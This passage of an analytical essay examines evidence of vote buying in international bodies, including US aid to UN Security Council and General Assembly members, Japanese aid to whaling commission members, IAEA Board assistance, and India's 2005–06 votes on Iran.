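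*Buying Votes and International Organizations*, an earlier draft of the study by Dreher, Lang and colleagues, reported that British and French aid also goes to members that vote with the donor. IMF loans, however, were linked only to voting with the United States, as one would expect if the United States has far more influence over the IMF than Britain or France does.

The individual cases are less persuasive than the statistics. Tanzania fits the theory as a friendly country, since its US aid rose from $38 million to $116 million when it joined the Council in 1975. Ecuador, whose president had turned away from the United States, served in 1991 and 1992. Its US aid fell while its World Bank funding rose, and it voted with the United States on 12 resolutions about Iraq and abstained on two. But the World Bank increase, from $45 million to $213 million, came in 1990, before Ecuador had cast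 any votes. It may have been an advance payment or unrelated to the Council.

Cuba had left both the World Bank and the IMF by the mid-1960s, so it couldn't have borrowed from them however it voted in 1990 and 1991. Its case is therefore no test of whether countries were rewarded for their votes, though Dreher and colleagues offer it as the example of a hostile member that got nothing from anyone.

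### The missing majority of 2003

The best-known failure to assemble a majority on the Council does not appear in the voting data because the sponsors never put their resolution to a vote. In early 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a text that would have cleared the way for the invasion of Iraq. Bulgaria's support gave them four votes. China, France, Germany, Russia and Syria opposed it. To reach nine votes, the sponsors needed five of the six undecided members: Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan.

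Dreher and Vreeland repeat Eldar's claim that the United States tried to buy votes among the elected members, which the White House denied. The reports mostly concern things these governments were known to want, without stated terms for an exchange. Chile, for example, had negotiated a trade agreement that was awaiting signature, and Mexico had long hoped for a deal on its migrants in the United States. Pakistan was already receiving a lot of American aid as an ally in the war in Afghanistan. With so many dealings under way, a government could worry about what might happen if it refused, even if Washington made no explicit offer.

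According to Dreher and colleagues, Guinea's World Bank money rose by $145 million and its IMF money by $5 million in 2001, the year it won its Security Council seat. In November 2002 Guinea voted for Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a last chance to disarm. Every other member, including Syria, also voted for it, so Guinea's vote is poor evidence of vote-buying. A few months later, Guinea did not commit itself when the sponsors needed its vote on a contested question, so if the loans were meant to buy its vote on Iraq, they failed.

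The six had several reasons to hold out. The war was very unpopular with voters in Mexico and Chile, and UN inspectors in Iraq were still working and wanted more time. France was also competing for their votes. Its foreign minister toured the three African members in March, and it was an important donor to Cameroon and Guinea. On 10 March President Jacques Chirac announced that France would vote no whatever happened.

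Dal Bó's model implies that the French announcement should have made the votes cheaper. If a veto was certain, no elected member's vote could pass the resolution, so the sponsors no longer had to compensate anyone for its passage, only for the vote cost. They still wanted nine votes so they could say that most of the Council supported them. They didn't get nine, which suggests that the vote cost was very high for at least two of the six.

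A buyer was also in a weak position, because it needed five votes and had only six possible sellers. If one refused, each of the other five became pivotal.

The United States also had a limit on what it would pay. It was prepared to invade without a resolution, so a majority was worth only what approval would add, such as more allies and less criticism. It valued these benefits much less than the war itself. The sponsors abandoned the resolution on 17 March, and the invasion began within days.

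Iraq was the most closely watched question in the world at the time, so this case does not show that Council votes are generally too expensive to buy. A government that sells its vote on an obscure sanctions committee faces little blame at home, and if it keeps the sale quiet enough, the sale will go unreported.

### Votes in the General Assembly

Researchers have many more disagreements to study in the General Assembly. Every UN member votes there, and most resolutions aren't binding, so sponsors lose little by forcing a vote they may not win. *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General Assembly* (Hug and Hoyland 2020) traces the research back to early studies of whether aid affected the admission of Communist China. Interest grew in the 1980s, when the State Department began to report on how aid recipients voted.

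The connection between votes and aid is fairly large. Dreher and colleagues estimate that a country that raises its agreement with the United States by ten percentage points gets about 17 percent more US aid the following year and about 14 percent more from the World Bank. They find no clear effect on IMF loans. These estimates compare each country with itself over time, but they show votes predicting money. That pattern would appear if the United States rewarded agreement or if it simply helped governments as relations improved.

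Carter and Stone try to measure whether aid changes votes by estimating how governments respond when they expect to gain or lose it. They conclude that democracies vote with the United States so often largely because American threats and rewards are more credible when aimed at them. Congress makes it difficult for a president to increase aid to an autocracy in return for a vote, so an autocrat has less reason to believe the offer. They find vote buying both during and after the Cold War.

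If this is right, aid buys some of the votes that seem to reflect shared democratic values. But democracies do share more views with the United States than autocracies do, and nobody can observe the influence of shared views and aid separately. The result therefore depends on how well the statistical model estimates what each government would have wanted without the aid.

Heidland, Michael and colleagues (2025) are more confident. In *Identifying Mutual Interests*, a review of what donors gain from aid, they conclude that US aid rises before important UN votes and that recipients then move towards the donor's position. They also treat Kuziemko and Werker's premium as powerful evidence that donors buy votes, although that study didn't examine how countries voted. On China, they cite one study that found recipients of Chinese aid support China more and another that found no such pattern for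 its Belt and Road infrastructure programme.

One reason for doubt is that the United States has seldom followed a consistent policy of paying for votes, and a reward can't do much to shift votes if it rarely depends on them. Congress told the government in 1983 to consider UN voting when it allocated aid, but repealed the instruction in 1990. The Heritage Foundation (2024), a conservative think tank, says that UN votes have hardly counted in aid decisions since then. In another paper, Heritage adds that the government never applied the idea systematically and that studies disagree about whether aid influenced votes. Heritage wants Washington to tie aid to votes, so it has a reason to play down any existing link.

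The United States made an open threat in December 2017, when the General Assembly was about to vote on a resolution rejecting American recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital. President Trump said, "Let them vote against us; we'll save a lot," in remarks quoted by the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. The resolution passed the next day, 128 to 9. Egypt and Jordan, which both depended heavily on American aid, voted for it. The threat may have had some effect on the 35 countries that abstained and the 21 that didn't vote, but it did not come close to changing the result.

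Alternatively, governments may use their votes to advertise themselves to donors. *Diplomatic Leverage and Political Signaling* (Kamanga 2025) studied 93 developing countries and found that both voting with the United States and the size and make-up of a country's delegation to the General Assembly were related to the aid that rich countries committed. Donors wouldn't pay for a country to send more diplomats to New York, so the delegation finding suggests that recipients seek aid in several ways at once, and that a friendly vote can be part of that effort even if no one has made an offer.

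### The aid cuts of 2025

In 2025 the United States cut much of the money it could have used to buy votes. The administration ended 83 percent of the projects run by its aid agency, USAID, and stopped all development aid to some countries, including Senegal, as Heidland and colleagues describe. Total US aid fell by nearly 57 percent that year, according to preliminary OECD figures reported by the Guyana Inquirer.

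The cuts could eventually provide the missing test. If aid had been changing votes, countries that lost a lot of it should move away from the United States more than similar countries that had little to lose. If aid had only rewarded agreement, their votes should not change. *USAID Cuts Weaken U.S. Influence at the United Nations*, a commentary from the think tank CSIS, predicts that the United States will lose some leverage, but this is a judgment rather than a measured effect.

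Countries have voted with the United States less often since Trump returned to office. Good Authority's *The world isn't moving away from the U.S* (2026) warns that this doesn't necessarily mean other countries have changed their positions, because agreement also falls when only the United States changes its own. In February 2025, for example, the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution that condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Countries that kept supporting Ukraine, as they had for three years, now disagreed with Washington. Measuring the effect of the cuts would require looking at votes on questions where American policy had stayed the same.

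The cuts also change a buyer's leverage. Washington can no longer threaten to cut aid to a government that has already lost it, though the United States can still use visas, tariffs and port fees, as it did before the shipping vote. Governments that still get aid have more reason to be careful, because they have just seen how quickly the money can disappear.

Some in Congress want a formal link between aid and votes again. A Senate bill, S. 2170, would bar aid to countries on the basis of their UN voting. According to a summary by Congress Docket, an unofficial tracker, a country could get an exemption only after a fundamental change in its leadership and policies. Such a rule would be a clumsy way to buy votes. A government that lost its aid would have little reason to support the United States on the next important resolution, because doing so wouldn't restore the aid.

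Hiding payments may matter less than it used to. *Divided Government and Multilateral Assistance* (2026), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva by the researchers who studied Congress's role, argues that the Trump administration doesn't try to conceal its foreign-policy deals. A president whose supporters will forgive an open payment to an unpopular government doesn't need the World Bank to disguise it, but he may still need the Bank if Congress refuses him the money. The researchers therefore expected that Democratic success in the 2026 midterm elections could push the administration back towards international lenders from 2027, unless its dislike of them proved stronger.

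## Aid, membership and voting in the International Whaling Commission

Votes in the International Whaling Commission are better evidence of vote buying than votes in the Security Council, because the commission deals only with whales and the biggest aid donors disagree. They have been on opposite sides since 1982, when the commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan wanted to lift the ban, while the United States, Britain and France wanted to keep it.

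Dippel used this dispute to test whether aid follows votes. In the years he studied, the commission met annually and voted openly, so he could compare each country's position with its aid for the same year. The membership fee was modest, and many countries with no whaling industry joined. Some of them later changed sides, but the donors did not. Britain voted with Japan on four of 163 proposals, and the United States voted with Japan on two.

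### Recruiting members and changing votes

Within three years of its founding in 1948, the commission had ten members, all with whaling industries. Many more countries joined between 1976 and 1982. Most were wealthy and did not hunt whales, and they helped form the majority that voted for the moratorium on commercial whaling, which took effect in 1986.

Membership grew from 40 in 1991 to 70 in 2006. The new members included landlocked countries such as Mongolia and Mali, both of which voted with Japan. By 2005, the pro-whaling bloc included 25 countries that received foreign aid, about 65 percent of all aid recipients in the commission.

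A buyer that recruits a new member gets something different from a buyer that changes an existing member's vote. The recruit may be cheaper, because it has no earlier position to abandon. But it only adds a vote to one side, while a member that switches also takes one away from the other. In a model in his appendix, Dippel shows that if a proposal needs a share k of the votes cast, one switch is worth

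1 / (1 − k)

new members. That is two recruits under a simple majority, but four under the three-quarters rule that protects the moratorium.

To turn the 2006 vote of 33 to 32 into a three-quarters majority, Japan would have needed either 63 more recruits, for a result of 96 to 32, or 16 opponents to switch sides, for a result of 49 to 16.

Because each "no" vote cancels out three "yes" votes, recruiting small states was a good way to block new whale sanctuaries but a poor way to end the ban on whaling.

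The anti-whaling side also recruited members. Dippel cites a press report that British diplomats persuaded many countries to join, though not in exchange for aid. Wealthier countries that joined from 2001 onwards, many of them recent members of the European Union, overwhelmingly voted against whaling. If nobody paid them, this was persuasion rather than vote buying. Like Mongolia, Luxembourg is landlocked and has no whaling industry, so a newcomer's lack of interest in whaling is not evidence that somebody bought its vote.

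In the early 1980s the United States also threatened to shut Japanese boats out of American fishing grounds unless Japan accepted the moratorium. The legal scholar David Caron concluded in 1995 that several whaling countries, including Japan, Norway and Iceland, would have opted out of the moratorium if they had not feared sanctions.

### Comparing donors as well as years

Early research looked only at Japan's aid. Miller and Dolsak (2007), in *Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy*, examined 26 developing countries from 1999 to 2004 and found that their voting records were significantly associated with the aid Japan gave them, after accounting for their needs and their economic ties with Japan. Strand and Tuman (2009) also found a link between whaling votes and Japanese aid to very small states in Latin America and the Caribbean.

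When Dippel reran the two studies with country fixed effects, neither result held. The countries that voted with Japan may therefore have differed from the others in lasting ways, such as being small islands, which tend to get a lot of aid per person. The results also didn't hold with clustered standard errors, which allow for one country's figures being related from year to year. Six years of data on 26 countries give up to 156 observations, but if each country's aid and votes hardly change over time, those observations contain little more information than 26 would.

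Dippel also objected that both studies left out what happens when a country joins and, by looking only at Japan, had no other donors to compare it with. A country that is opening up to the world may join the commission and attract more aid from every donor, including Japan, regardless of how it votes on whaling.

His solution was to compare across recipients, years and donors at once. For each year he calculated how often a country had voted the same way as Japan, ignoring abstentions and minor procedural votes. A country belonged to the pro-whaling bloc if the figure was above 75 percent and to the anti-whaling bloc if it was below 25 percent. Few countries fell in between. Simplified, his equation is

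aid per head = a × (recipient votes with Japan, donor is Japan) + b × (recipient votes with Japan, donor is the US, Britain or France) + donor–recipient baseline + donor–year baseline + controls + error.

The baselines work as in Kuziemko and Werker's equation, except that each donor has its own baseline for each recipient and for each year. The controls include the recipient's trade with the donor and its agreement with the donor in UN General Assembly votes. If a newly popular country attracts aid from all donors, a and b should both be positive, but if donors respond to whaling votes, a should still be positive and b should be negative.

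The data cover 148 aid recipients from 1982 to 2006. Dippel found that, on average, a country voting with Japan received about $11 more per head each year from Japan and $8 to $12 less from each of the other three donors. These are large changes, since Japan's aid averaged $7 per head across all recipients.

Greater popularity can't explain this pattern, but it could arise without any deal over whales if a country was moving away from its old patrons and towards Japan. Controlling for General Assembly votes reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

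### When the aid changed

To study timing, Dippel identified the year each country joined the pro-whaling bloc. This took some judgement. Senegal, for example, voted against Japan at one meeting, missed the next and then voted with Japan from 2004 to 2006. He reports that the few ambiguous cases do not affect the results.

The table shows how much annual aid per head differed from its baseline. The last column averages the change for the three anti-whaling donors, so their total change is about three times as large.

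| Year | Aid from Japan | Aid from each anti-whaling donor |
|---|---|---|
| Three years before joining the bloc | −$0.1 | −$8.6 |
| Two years before | −$0.4 | −$12.1 |
| One year before | $0.0 | −$12.2 |
| Year of joining | +$6.1 | −$12.0 |
| One year after | +$9.3 | −$14.5 |
| Two years after | +$18.2 | −$17.6 |
| Three or more years after | +$18.5 | −$19.5 |

Japanese aid to a country stayed at its baseline until that country joined the commission, then rose by about $9 per head after one year and by another $9 the year after. The increases are significant at the 1 percent level from the first year after joining. Dippel concludes that if Japan attracts votes with aid, it does so mainly by promising future aid.

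Aid from the other three donors had started to fall at least three years before the country joined, so that early decline could not have been punishment for its votes. Countries losing Western aid may have been looking for another donor, or Japan may have sought them out. When Dippel assumes the earlier decline would have continued, he finds no further drop after joining. He still finds a penalty of about $5 per person when he looks only at existing members.

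What a government gained by selling its vote depends on whether the later aid cuts were a punishment. By Dippel's separate estimates for the three donors, their combined aid ended up about $50 per head below its baseline. About $32 of that fall came before the country joined, and the remaining $18 would cancel out the whole increase from Japan. A government that expected such a punishment would have had little financial reason to join. If aid would have fallen anyway, Japan's money replaced part of the loss. The second explanation fits better with so many governments joining, but the estimates for the United States and France are too imprecise to settle the matter.

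The timing of Japan's aid is also less clear when Dippel measures percentage changes instead of dollars per head. On that measure, Japanese aid was already about double its baseline five years before a country joined and about 50 to 70 percent above it in the next four years, though most of the figures for those four years are not statistically significant. Aid then jumped to more than five times the baseline after the country joined, but Japan seems to have had growing ties with some of these countries beforehand.

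Most of the countries with the greatest influence on the estimate for Japan are small Caribbean island states: Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Grenada, St Kitts and Nevis, and St Lucia. Many other countries joined only in the last three years of the data, so there is little data on their aid after they joined.

### What $18 per head comes to

St Kitts and Nevis had roughly 47,000 people in 2006, so an aid increase of $18 per person would be about $850,000 a year. Mongolia had about 2.5 million people, so its increase would be about $45 million a year. The figure for Mongolia is much less reliable, because the estimate comes largely from tiny countries, where one new harbour can add a lot of aid per person.

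Each country has one vote, so a vote-buyer with a fixed budget would do best to approach the smallest states first. Dippel suggests that organizations could use double majorities, as the European Union does, so that a proposal needs support from enough members and those members must represent enough of the population. A bloc of small islands could not then pass a proposal without larger countries, though it might still block one if the required number of members were high enough.

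The average increase in a small country's aid, $850,000, is well below the $16 million a year in extra US aid that comes with a Security Council seat. Nobody knows how much of that increase was needed to get the vote, since a government that already favoured whaling might have voted with Japan anyway.

### Allegations and answers

Politicians and campaigners had accused Japan of buying votes long before Dippel's study. In 2001 New Zealand's prime minister said that Japan had been "caught red-handed", but the press report Dippel cites gave no details. Japan's alternate commissioner, Masayuki Komatsu, gave the country's most detailed denial in Scoop's *False Vote Buying Allegations* (2002). He challenged critics to name a developing country that did not receive Japanese aid, and pointed out that countries opposed to whaling received far more than Japan's supporters did.

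His published totals were $7.03 billion for India, which voted against whaling, and $31 million for St Vincent and the Grenadines, which usually voted with Japan. Per person, though, India had received about $7 and St Vincent almost $300.

Comparing Japan's aid to India and St Vincent, whether in total or per person, doesn't show whether Japan paid for votes. India would have received more money than St Vincent even if neither had joined the whaling commission, and small islands usually get more per person from all donors. A change in aid is better evidence, because a country's size, poverty and history with the donor stay about the same when its government changes its vote. India opposed whaling throughout, so Japan's aid to India can't show what Japan does when a country changes sides.

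Komatsu also said that the Caribbean members ate whale meat and that St Vincent had a quota of humpback whales. Fishing nations might well support what they call "sustainable use" of the sea without being paid. This could explain their votes, but not why Japan gave them more aid after they joined the bloc.

The second set of allegations followed the vote in St Kitts in June 2006. Shokichi Kina, an opposition member of Japan's parliament, had asked the government about its fisheries aid. McNeill's *Japanese 'vote-buying' could spell a disaster for dwindling whale numbers* reports that the government disclosed in a written reply that it had given St Kitts and Nevis 617 million yen (€4.2 million) the year before, Nicaragua about €8.1 million and Palau €3.9 million. All three voted with Japan for the declaration against the whaling ban.

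McNeill wrote that the reply revealed how Japan had won, "by buying the vote", but the reply disclosed payments and no conditions attached to them. Japan's chief negotiator, Joji Morishita, had already denied buying the result. He asked why critics singled out the commission's members when Japan gave aid to more than 100 countries. The director of Greenpeace Japan thought it "obvious" that the money had influenced the vote.

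The money was spread unevenly. It came to about €90 per person in St Kitts and nearly €200 in Palau, but only €1.50 in Nicaragua. Dippel's average of an extra $18 per person would have cost almost $100 million in Nicaragua, so it clearly can't apply to countries of every size.

The increase in Japan's aid to St Kitts is also suggestive. Komatsu's 2002 list put the total at $1.96 million, and the country received €4.2 million in 2005 alone. St Kitts was due to host the 2006 meeting, so a critic could see the increase as payment for hosting. But it had been voting with Japan since 1999, and a single building project could account for all of the 2005 aid.

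Campaigners also alleged that Japan paid the dues of some poor members, which can't vote while they are in arrears. Togo's delegation arrived late in St Kitts with $10,000 in cash. One vote decided the meeting's declaration, so it mattered whether Togo could vote. McNeill notes that nobody had proved the allegations about dues.

The third case came from London's *Sunday Times* in June 2010. *Japanese vote buying the buzz of whaling meet*, an Associated Press report in the *Jamaica Observer*, describes how reporters posed as representatives of a Swiss billionaire who wanted to buy votes against whaling. They secretly filmed officials from six developing countries, who indicated that any offer would have to be better than what they already got from Japan. Tanzania's chief delegate said that he had accepted trips to Japan and had declined the free "massages" offered to him there.

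The newspaper also reported that somebody had prepaid the $6,000 hotel bill of the commission's acting chairman, Anthony Liverpool of Antigua and Barbuda. It traced the credit card used to a Japanese travel company in Houston. Liverpool replied that there was "nothing extremely odd about that". Japan denied wrongdoing. Hideki Moronuki, an official at its fisheries ministry, said that helping developing countries was national policy, not a bribe.

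The filming is good evidence that some officials were willing to discuss a price. It is weaker evidence of what Japan had paid, because officials negotiating with a billionaire had a reason to exaggerate the rival offer. The trips and the hotel bill benefited individuals rather than their governments, so they raise questions of ordinary bribery.

Together, the statistics are stronger evidence than any of these stories because they show that aid usually rose after countries joined Japan's side. They can't show that Japan made the aid conditional on votes, or that any particular government would have voted differently without it.

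### What the votes achieved

Japan's clearest victory was the 2006 declaration, but it left the moratorium in place. Contested votes then largely stopped for some years while members looked for a compromise. In 2010 they considered suspending the moratorium for ten years but did not agree to it.

In September 2018 the commission voted 41 to 27 against a Japanese plan to reopen commercial whaling. Japan's side won fewer votes than in 2006, when it was already far short of the number needed to end the ban. If Japan had been buying votes for that purpose, it failed. It left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, which achieved part of its aim.

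Dippel asked why Japan did not leave earlier, since a country that withdraws is no longer bound by the commission's rules. He thought that the threat of sanctions had deterred it, and that half the votes were enough for many smaller decisions. Another reason to stay was that Japan's side could block any new sanctuary with just over a quarter of the votes.

The commission has tried to protect its voting from outside money. In 2011, a year after the *Sunday Times* story, it required members to pay their dues by bank transfer from a government account, which rules out cash and direct payments from third parties. But a donor can still give a government aid that frees up its own money for the dues, so the reform makes outside funding of dues harder but not impossible.

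Staying away can be as effective as voting. In 2022 a group of pro-whaling members walked out before a vote on the South Atlantic sanctuary, leaving the meeting without a quorum. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024), members could not agree on new quorum rules at their 2024 meeting in Lima, but the acting chair ruled on what would count as a quorum, which allowed voting to go ahead. Members did agree on rule changes to encourage governments to pay their dues. The commission also heard and condemned an account of "influence and intimidation against Benin" (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2024).

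Japan's former allies kept up their campaign after it left the commission. In Lima, Antigua and Barbuda proposed ending the moratorium, and a group of mostly West and Central African members wanted the commission to recognise whaling as a source of food security. The Tico Times' *Global Whaling Ban Stays in Place After IWC Meeting* (2024) reports that the sponsors dropped both proposals for lack of support. The campaign group Humane Society International said the food proposal was really about being "a good ally to pro-whaling Japan". The commission also adopted a European resolution supporting the moratorium, according to OceanCare's *IWC meeting strengthens whaling moratorium*.

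Antigua and Barbuda tried again at the October 2026 meeting in Hobart with a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales, co-sponsored by Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo. Alberts reports that Grenada, which was not a sponsor, withdrew the text on the last day. OceanCare's *IWC70* adds that Antigua and Barbuda then tried and failed to block the commission's budget.

Environmental groups see these African and Caribbean governments as still representing Tokyo, according to Correio do Brasil's *Fracassa proposta para criação de santuário de baleias no Atlântico Sul* (2026). Their loyalty fits that view if Japan still rewards them, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that they believe in what they are voting for. Dippel's data end in 2006, so they don't cover any change in Japanese aid to these countries after 2019.

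The pro-whaling side still has enough votes to block proposals that need a three-quarters majority. In Hobart, the proposal for a South Atlantic sanctuary received 39 votes in favor and 18 against, with two abstentions. Participants described it as four votes short, but this is correct only if the four votes came from opponents switching sides, which would have made the result 43 to 14. If no opponent switched to yes, the sponsors would have needed five opponents to abstain or stay away, or 15 more countries to vote yes.

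Some supporters of the sanctuary did not attend. taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026) names Finland and Luxembourg, whose two votes would not have been enough to pass it. Correio do Brasil puts attendance at 67 of the 89 members, while Alberts reports that all 89 took part. The lower figure fits better with the 59 countries that voted or abstained. If it is right, 22 members were absent, and votes in favour from 15 of them would have passed the sanctuary.

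## Aid and votes on the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency

Few governments in the whaling commission have much to lose from its decisions. The stakes are higher on the IAEA's Board of Governors, which judges whether states have kept their nuclear commitments and can report them to the UN Security Council. People who want international oversight of AI often cite the Agency as a model. If governments can buy votes on its Board, then technical expertise and high stakes don't keep money out of such decisions.

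### Help in exchange for inspections

The Agency's technical cooperation programme is a side payment in a general sense. According to Getmansky's *Who Gets What from IOs?*, a statistical study of who receives the programme's help, developing countries value it as development aid, while richer countries see it as what they give in return for letting the Agency concentrate on inspections and safety. That bargain covers all member states, however they vote. If the programme were used to buy votes, states on the Board should get more help than others.

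A government applies for aid through its representatives at the Agency's headquarters in Vienna. Its proposal has to include a work plan, a timetable and a cost, and explain why the project needs nuclear technology. The Agency's staff return the proposal with comments, usually several times, and then send a recommendation to the Board, which makes the final decision on funding.

Staff consider whether the project has strong government support and whether the country can run it safely. States that pay their expected share into the programme's fund get preference. No formal rule ties assistance to a state's record on nuclear weapons, but in 2006 the Agency refused to help Iran with the safety of a research reactor because of proliferation concerns.

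A buyer could use this process by putting pressure on the staff. The United States could have done so because it supplied a quarter of the fund between 2004 and 2012. Board members could also approve one another's projects as favours.

Getmansky's data cover 157 member countries from 2004 to 2012, or 1,313 country-years. Her introduction gives the period as 2000 to 2004, which must be a slip, because the annual figures she uses begin in 2004. The sums are small, with a mean of $403,457 and a median of $346,741 per country-year in 2009 dollars, and few countries received more than $1 million in a year. The mean seems to leave out countries that received nothing, since dividing the fund's total spending by the number of recipients gives almost the same figure.

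### What a Board seat brings

After controlling for factors such as national income and population, Getmansky finds that Board members are, on average, no more likely than other countries to get assistance, and that those that get it don't receive significantly more than other recipients.

A difference appears only when she takes account of each country's politics. She measures how far a country's voting in the UN General Assembly is from that of the United States, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the furthest away). Simplified, her model of who gets assistance is

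log-odds of assistance = a × (on the Board) + b × distance + g × (on the Board × distance) + controls.

The odds are the chance of getting assistance divided by the chance of getting none. She estimates a at −6.58 and g at 14.55, so a seat changes the log-odds by

−6.58 + 14.55 × distance.

This is positive for countries more than about 0.45 from the United States and negative for closer ones. She models the amount of assistance separately, including only recipients and controlling for what each country received the year before.

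| What a seat changes | Nearer the United States | Further from the United States |
|---|---|---|
| chance of getting any assistance | about 70 percentage points lower (distance 0.05–0.1) | about 10 points higher (distance 0.75 or more) |
| amount, for elected members | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| amount, for designated members | 23% lower, but not significant (distance 0.6) | 77% higher (distance 0.75) |

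The large drop in aid to America's friends is probably not a punishment. Many of them are rich countries with advanced nuclear industries, and such countries often sit on the Board and don't apply for help.

The result that matters for vote buying, the gain for distant countries, is fragile. The coefficient g is significant only at the 10 percent level. When Getmansky drops the half of the sample closer to the United States, g becomes significant at the 5 percent level, and she calls the two sets of results similar. But in the smaller sample a seat starts to help only at a distance of about 0.80. At 0.75, roughly where South Africa stands, the estimated effect of a seat is positive in the full sample but negative in the smaller one.

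The 77 percent increase has a wide confidence interval, from 21 to 159 percent, and applies only to designated members. Most of those are advanced nuclear states that serve year after year, so the estimate must depend on a handful of countries. Getmansky's classification of members also looks unreliable. She describes Cuba as an elected member in one place and a designated member in another, and her shares of country-years for elected and designated members add up to more than the total share on the Board.

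Even if the estimates are right, the amounts are modest. A ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of receiving the average sum is worth about $40,000 a year, and 77 percent of that sum is about $310,000. The extra US aid that comes with a Security Council seat is $16 million a year, more than 50 times the larger figure.

### Payment for cooperation and other explanations

One would expect this pattern if the United States used the programme to pay for cooperation, since it would not need to pay friendly governments and would pay others only while they had a vote.

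Getmansky finds a similar and statistically stronger pattern for the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more access to information and sites. Joining is voluntary, but the United States has pressed states to do so. Countries politically far from the United States were more likely to get assistance, and got more of it, when they were members. For a country like Cuba, the increase was 27 percent. The United Arab Emirates received less than $100,000 a year on average before it signed in 2009, and $455,700 that year. But it was also preparing to build its first nuclear power plants, so it needed more help anyway.

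Her main example of the benefits of a Board seat is Syria, which served in 2005 and 2006. Its assistance had been around $500,000 a year. After its term, assistance rose to $1,296,000 and then fell to $838,000, for projects that the Board had approved while Syria was a member. But in February 2006 Syria was one of only three members that voted against reporting Iran to the Security Council, so any attempt to buy its support on Iran with this money failed.

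A Board seat could also lead to more assistance without any deal. A government that serves on the Board may send more diplomats to Vienna, learn which proposals succeed and apply more often. The Agency publishes the assistance it gives but not the requests it refuses, so Getmansky can't tell a country that was turned down from one that never asked. She argues that this doesn't undermine her result for distant countries, because nothing suggests that they avoid applying. That answers only part of the objection, since a seat might still lead them to apply more often.

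Her models also have no country fixed effects. A country that is expanding its nuclear programme may want both a Board seat and more technical help, so the seat could appear to bring the help even if the expansion explains both. This makes her evidence weaker than the evidence on Security Council members.

Getmansky's study is evidence that a seat on the Board may bring some countries more aid. She did not examine how members voted, so the study provides no evidence that anyone bought a recorded vote.

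### India's vote against Iran

The case closest to a purchased vote on the Board involved India and a much larger reward. On 18 July 2005 the United States promised to seek full civilian nuclear cooperation with India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Congress had to change American law to allow this cooperation. The United States also wanted the Board to report Iran to the Security Council, and India's foreign minister spoke against this on a visit to Tehran in early September.

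At a House International Relations Committee hearing on 8 September, members of Congress linked the nuclear agreement to India's position on Iran. Tom Lantos, the committee's senior Democrat, supported the agreement but said there was "quid pro quo in international relations" (House International Relations Committee, *The U.S. and India*, 2005). He warned that anything less than India's full support on Iran would "imperil" nuclear cooperation. He later said that India would "pay a very heavy price" for disregarding American concerns, in an exchange reprinted in Varadarajan's *A revealing transcript* (2005). The administration's witnesses were milder. Nicholas Burns of the State Department said that the two governments shared a goal and were discussing tactics.

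On 24 September the Board voted on a resolution from Britain, France and Germany, which found that Iran had not complied with its inspection agreement but put off deciding whether to report Iran to the Security Council. The resolution passed by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, and India voted in favour.

India supported the resolution but disagreed with its main finding, that Iran was in non-compliance. Its statement to the Board, the Indian Embassy's *Explanation of Vote on Draft Resolution on the Iran Nuclear Issue* (2005), called that finding "not justified". India said it supported the text because the Europeans had met its two main concerns by allowing more time for talks and keeping the matter within the Agency for now.

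In the Ministry of External Affairs' *Press Briefing by Foreign Secretary on the events in UN and IAEA* (2005), India's foreign secretary, Shyam Saran, explained why India did not join other non-aligned countries in abstaining. He said India had persuaded the Europeans to make both concessions, and it would have been wrong to abstain after getting what it asked for. When a reporter asked about American pressure, he replied that India had dealt mainly with the Europeans, and that the United States had not got the immediate report to the Security Council that it wanted. Asked about a link to the nuclear agreement, the ministry's spokesperson said, "Nothing could be further from the truth," in the *Briefing by MEA Official Spokesperson on Draft Resolution on Iran in IAEA* (2005).

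Lantos, by contrast, told another House panel soon after the vote that India had decided its relationship with the United States mattered more than accommodating Iran. The Indian government's left-wing allies accused it of "surrendering" to American pressure, Rediff reported, and the defence minister denied the accusation.

The pressure became more open before the next important vote. In January 2006 the American ambassador, David Mulford, said that the nuclear agreement could "die in Congress" if India did not vote to send Iran to the Security Council, according to CBS News' *Ambassador Warns India On Nuke Deal*. India's foreign secretary called him in to complain. Mulford said reporters had taken his remarks out of context, according to Outlook India's *The Mulford Madness*.

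On 4 February the Board voted to report Iran. A minister later told the Indian Parliament that 27 members, again including India, had voted in favour, 3 had voted against and 5 had abstained.

### A bribe, a threat or a change of interest

India's explanation of its September vote is plausible, because the resolution was softer than the United States had wanted. Several other developing countries also voted for it without having a nuclear agreement at stake. That explanation doesn't apply to the February vote, when India supported reporting Iran, the step it had taken credit for preventing. But India had reasons to change its position apart from the American agreement. Iran had resumed work on uranium enrichment in January, and Russia and China, which had abstained in September, also voted to report it.

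Varadarajan (2007) reported in *India's anti-Iran votes were coerced, says former U.S. official* that Stephen Rademaker, a senior State Department official at the time of both votes, told an audience in New Delhi in February 2007 that India's votes had been "coerced". Mulford called the report inaccurate and pointed out that Rademaker was "not a U.S. official", having left the government two months earlier. Varadarajan's newspaper, *The Hindu*, stood by its story. Rademaker's former job makes him a better witness than most, but one disputed account of a talk can't establish why the Indian government voted as it did.

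If the American agreement did change India's votes, "threat" describes the method better than "bribe". The United States had made its promise seven weeks before the hearing, and India was already counting on it. Lantos warned India that it might lose what it had been promised, and offered no additional reward.

The threat was also unusually credible. Congress had to pass a law for the agreement to go ahead, so it could punish India by doing nothing. The administration's ambassador could present the danger as a prediction about Congress, so the administration did not have to make a threat itself. Both governments could then deny making a deal over the vote.

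It is harder to say whether the benefit was unrelated to the question before the Board. Nuclear trade with India had no bearing on whether Iran had broken its inspection agreement. But the US-India nuclear deal was partly about cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons, and Lantos said India's opposition to the United States on Iran went against his understanding of the deal's purpose. On that view, he was asking India to keep its side of an existing bargain.

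*India and the Iranian Nuclear Standoff*, an article from an Indian defence think tank, offers a third explanation, that the vote was a move from a foreign policy based on principle to one based on national interest, after India's 1998 nuclear tests and the 2005 agreement had changed its position in the world. This may well be right, but if India's interest changed because the United States had offered it something valuable, the offer still helped to produce the vote.

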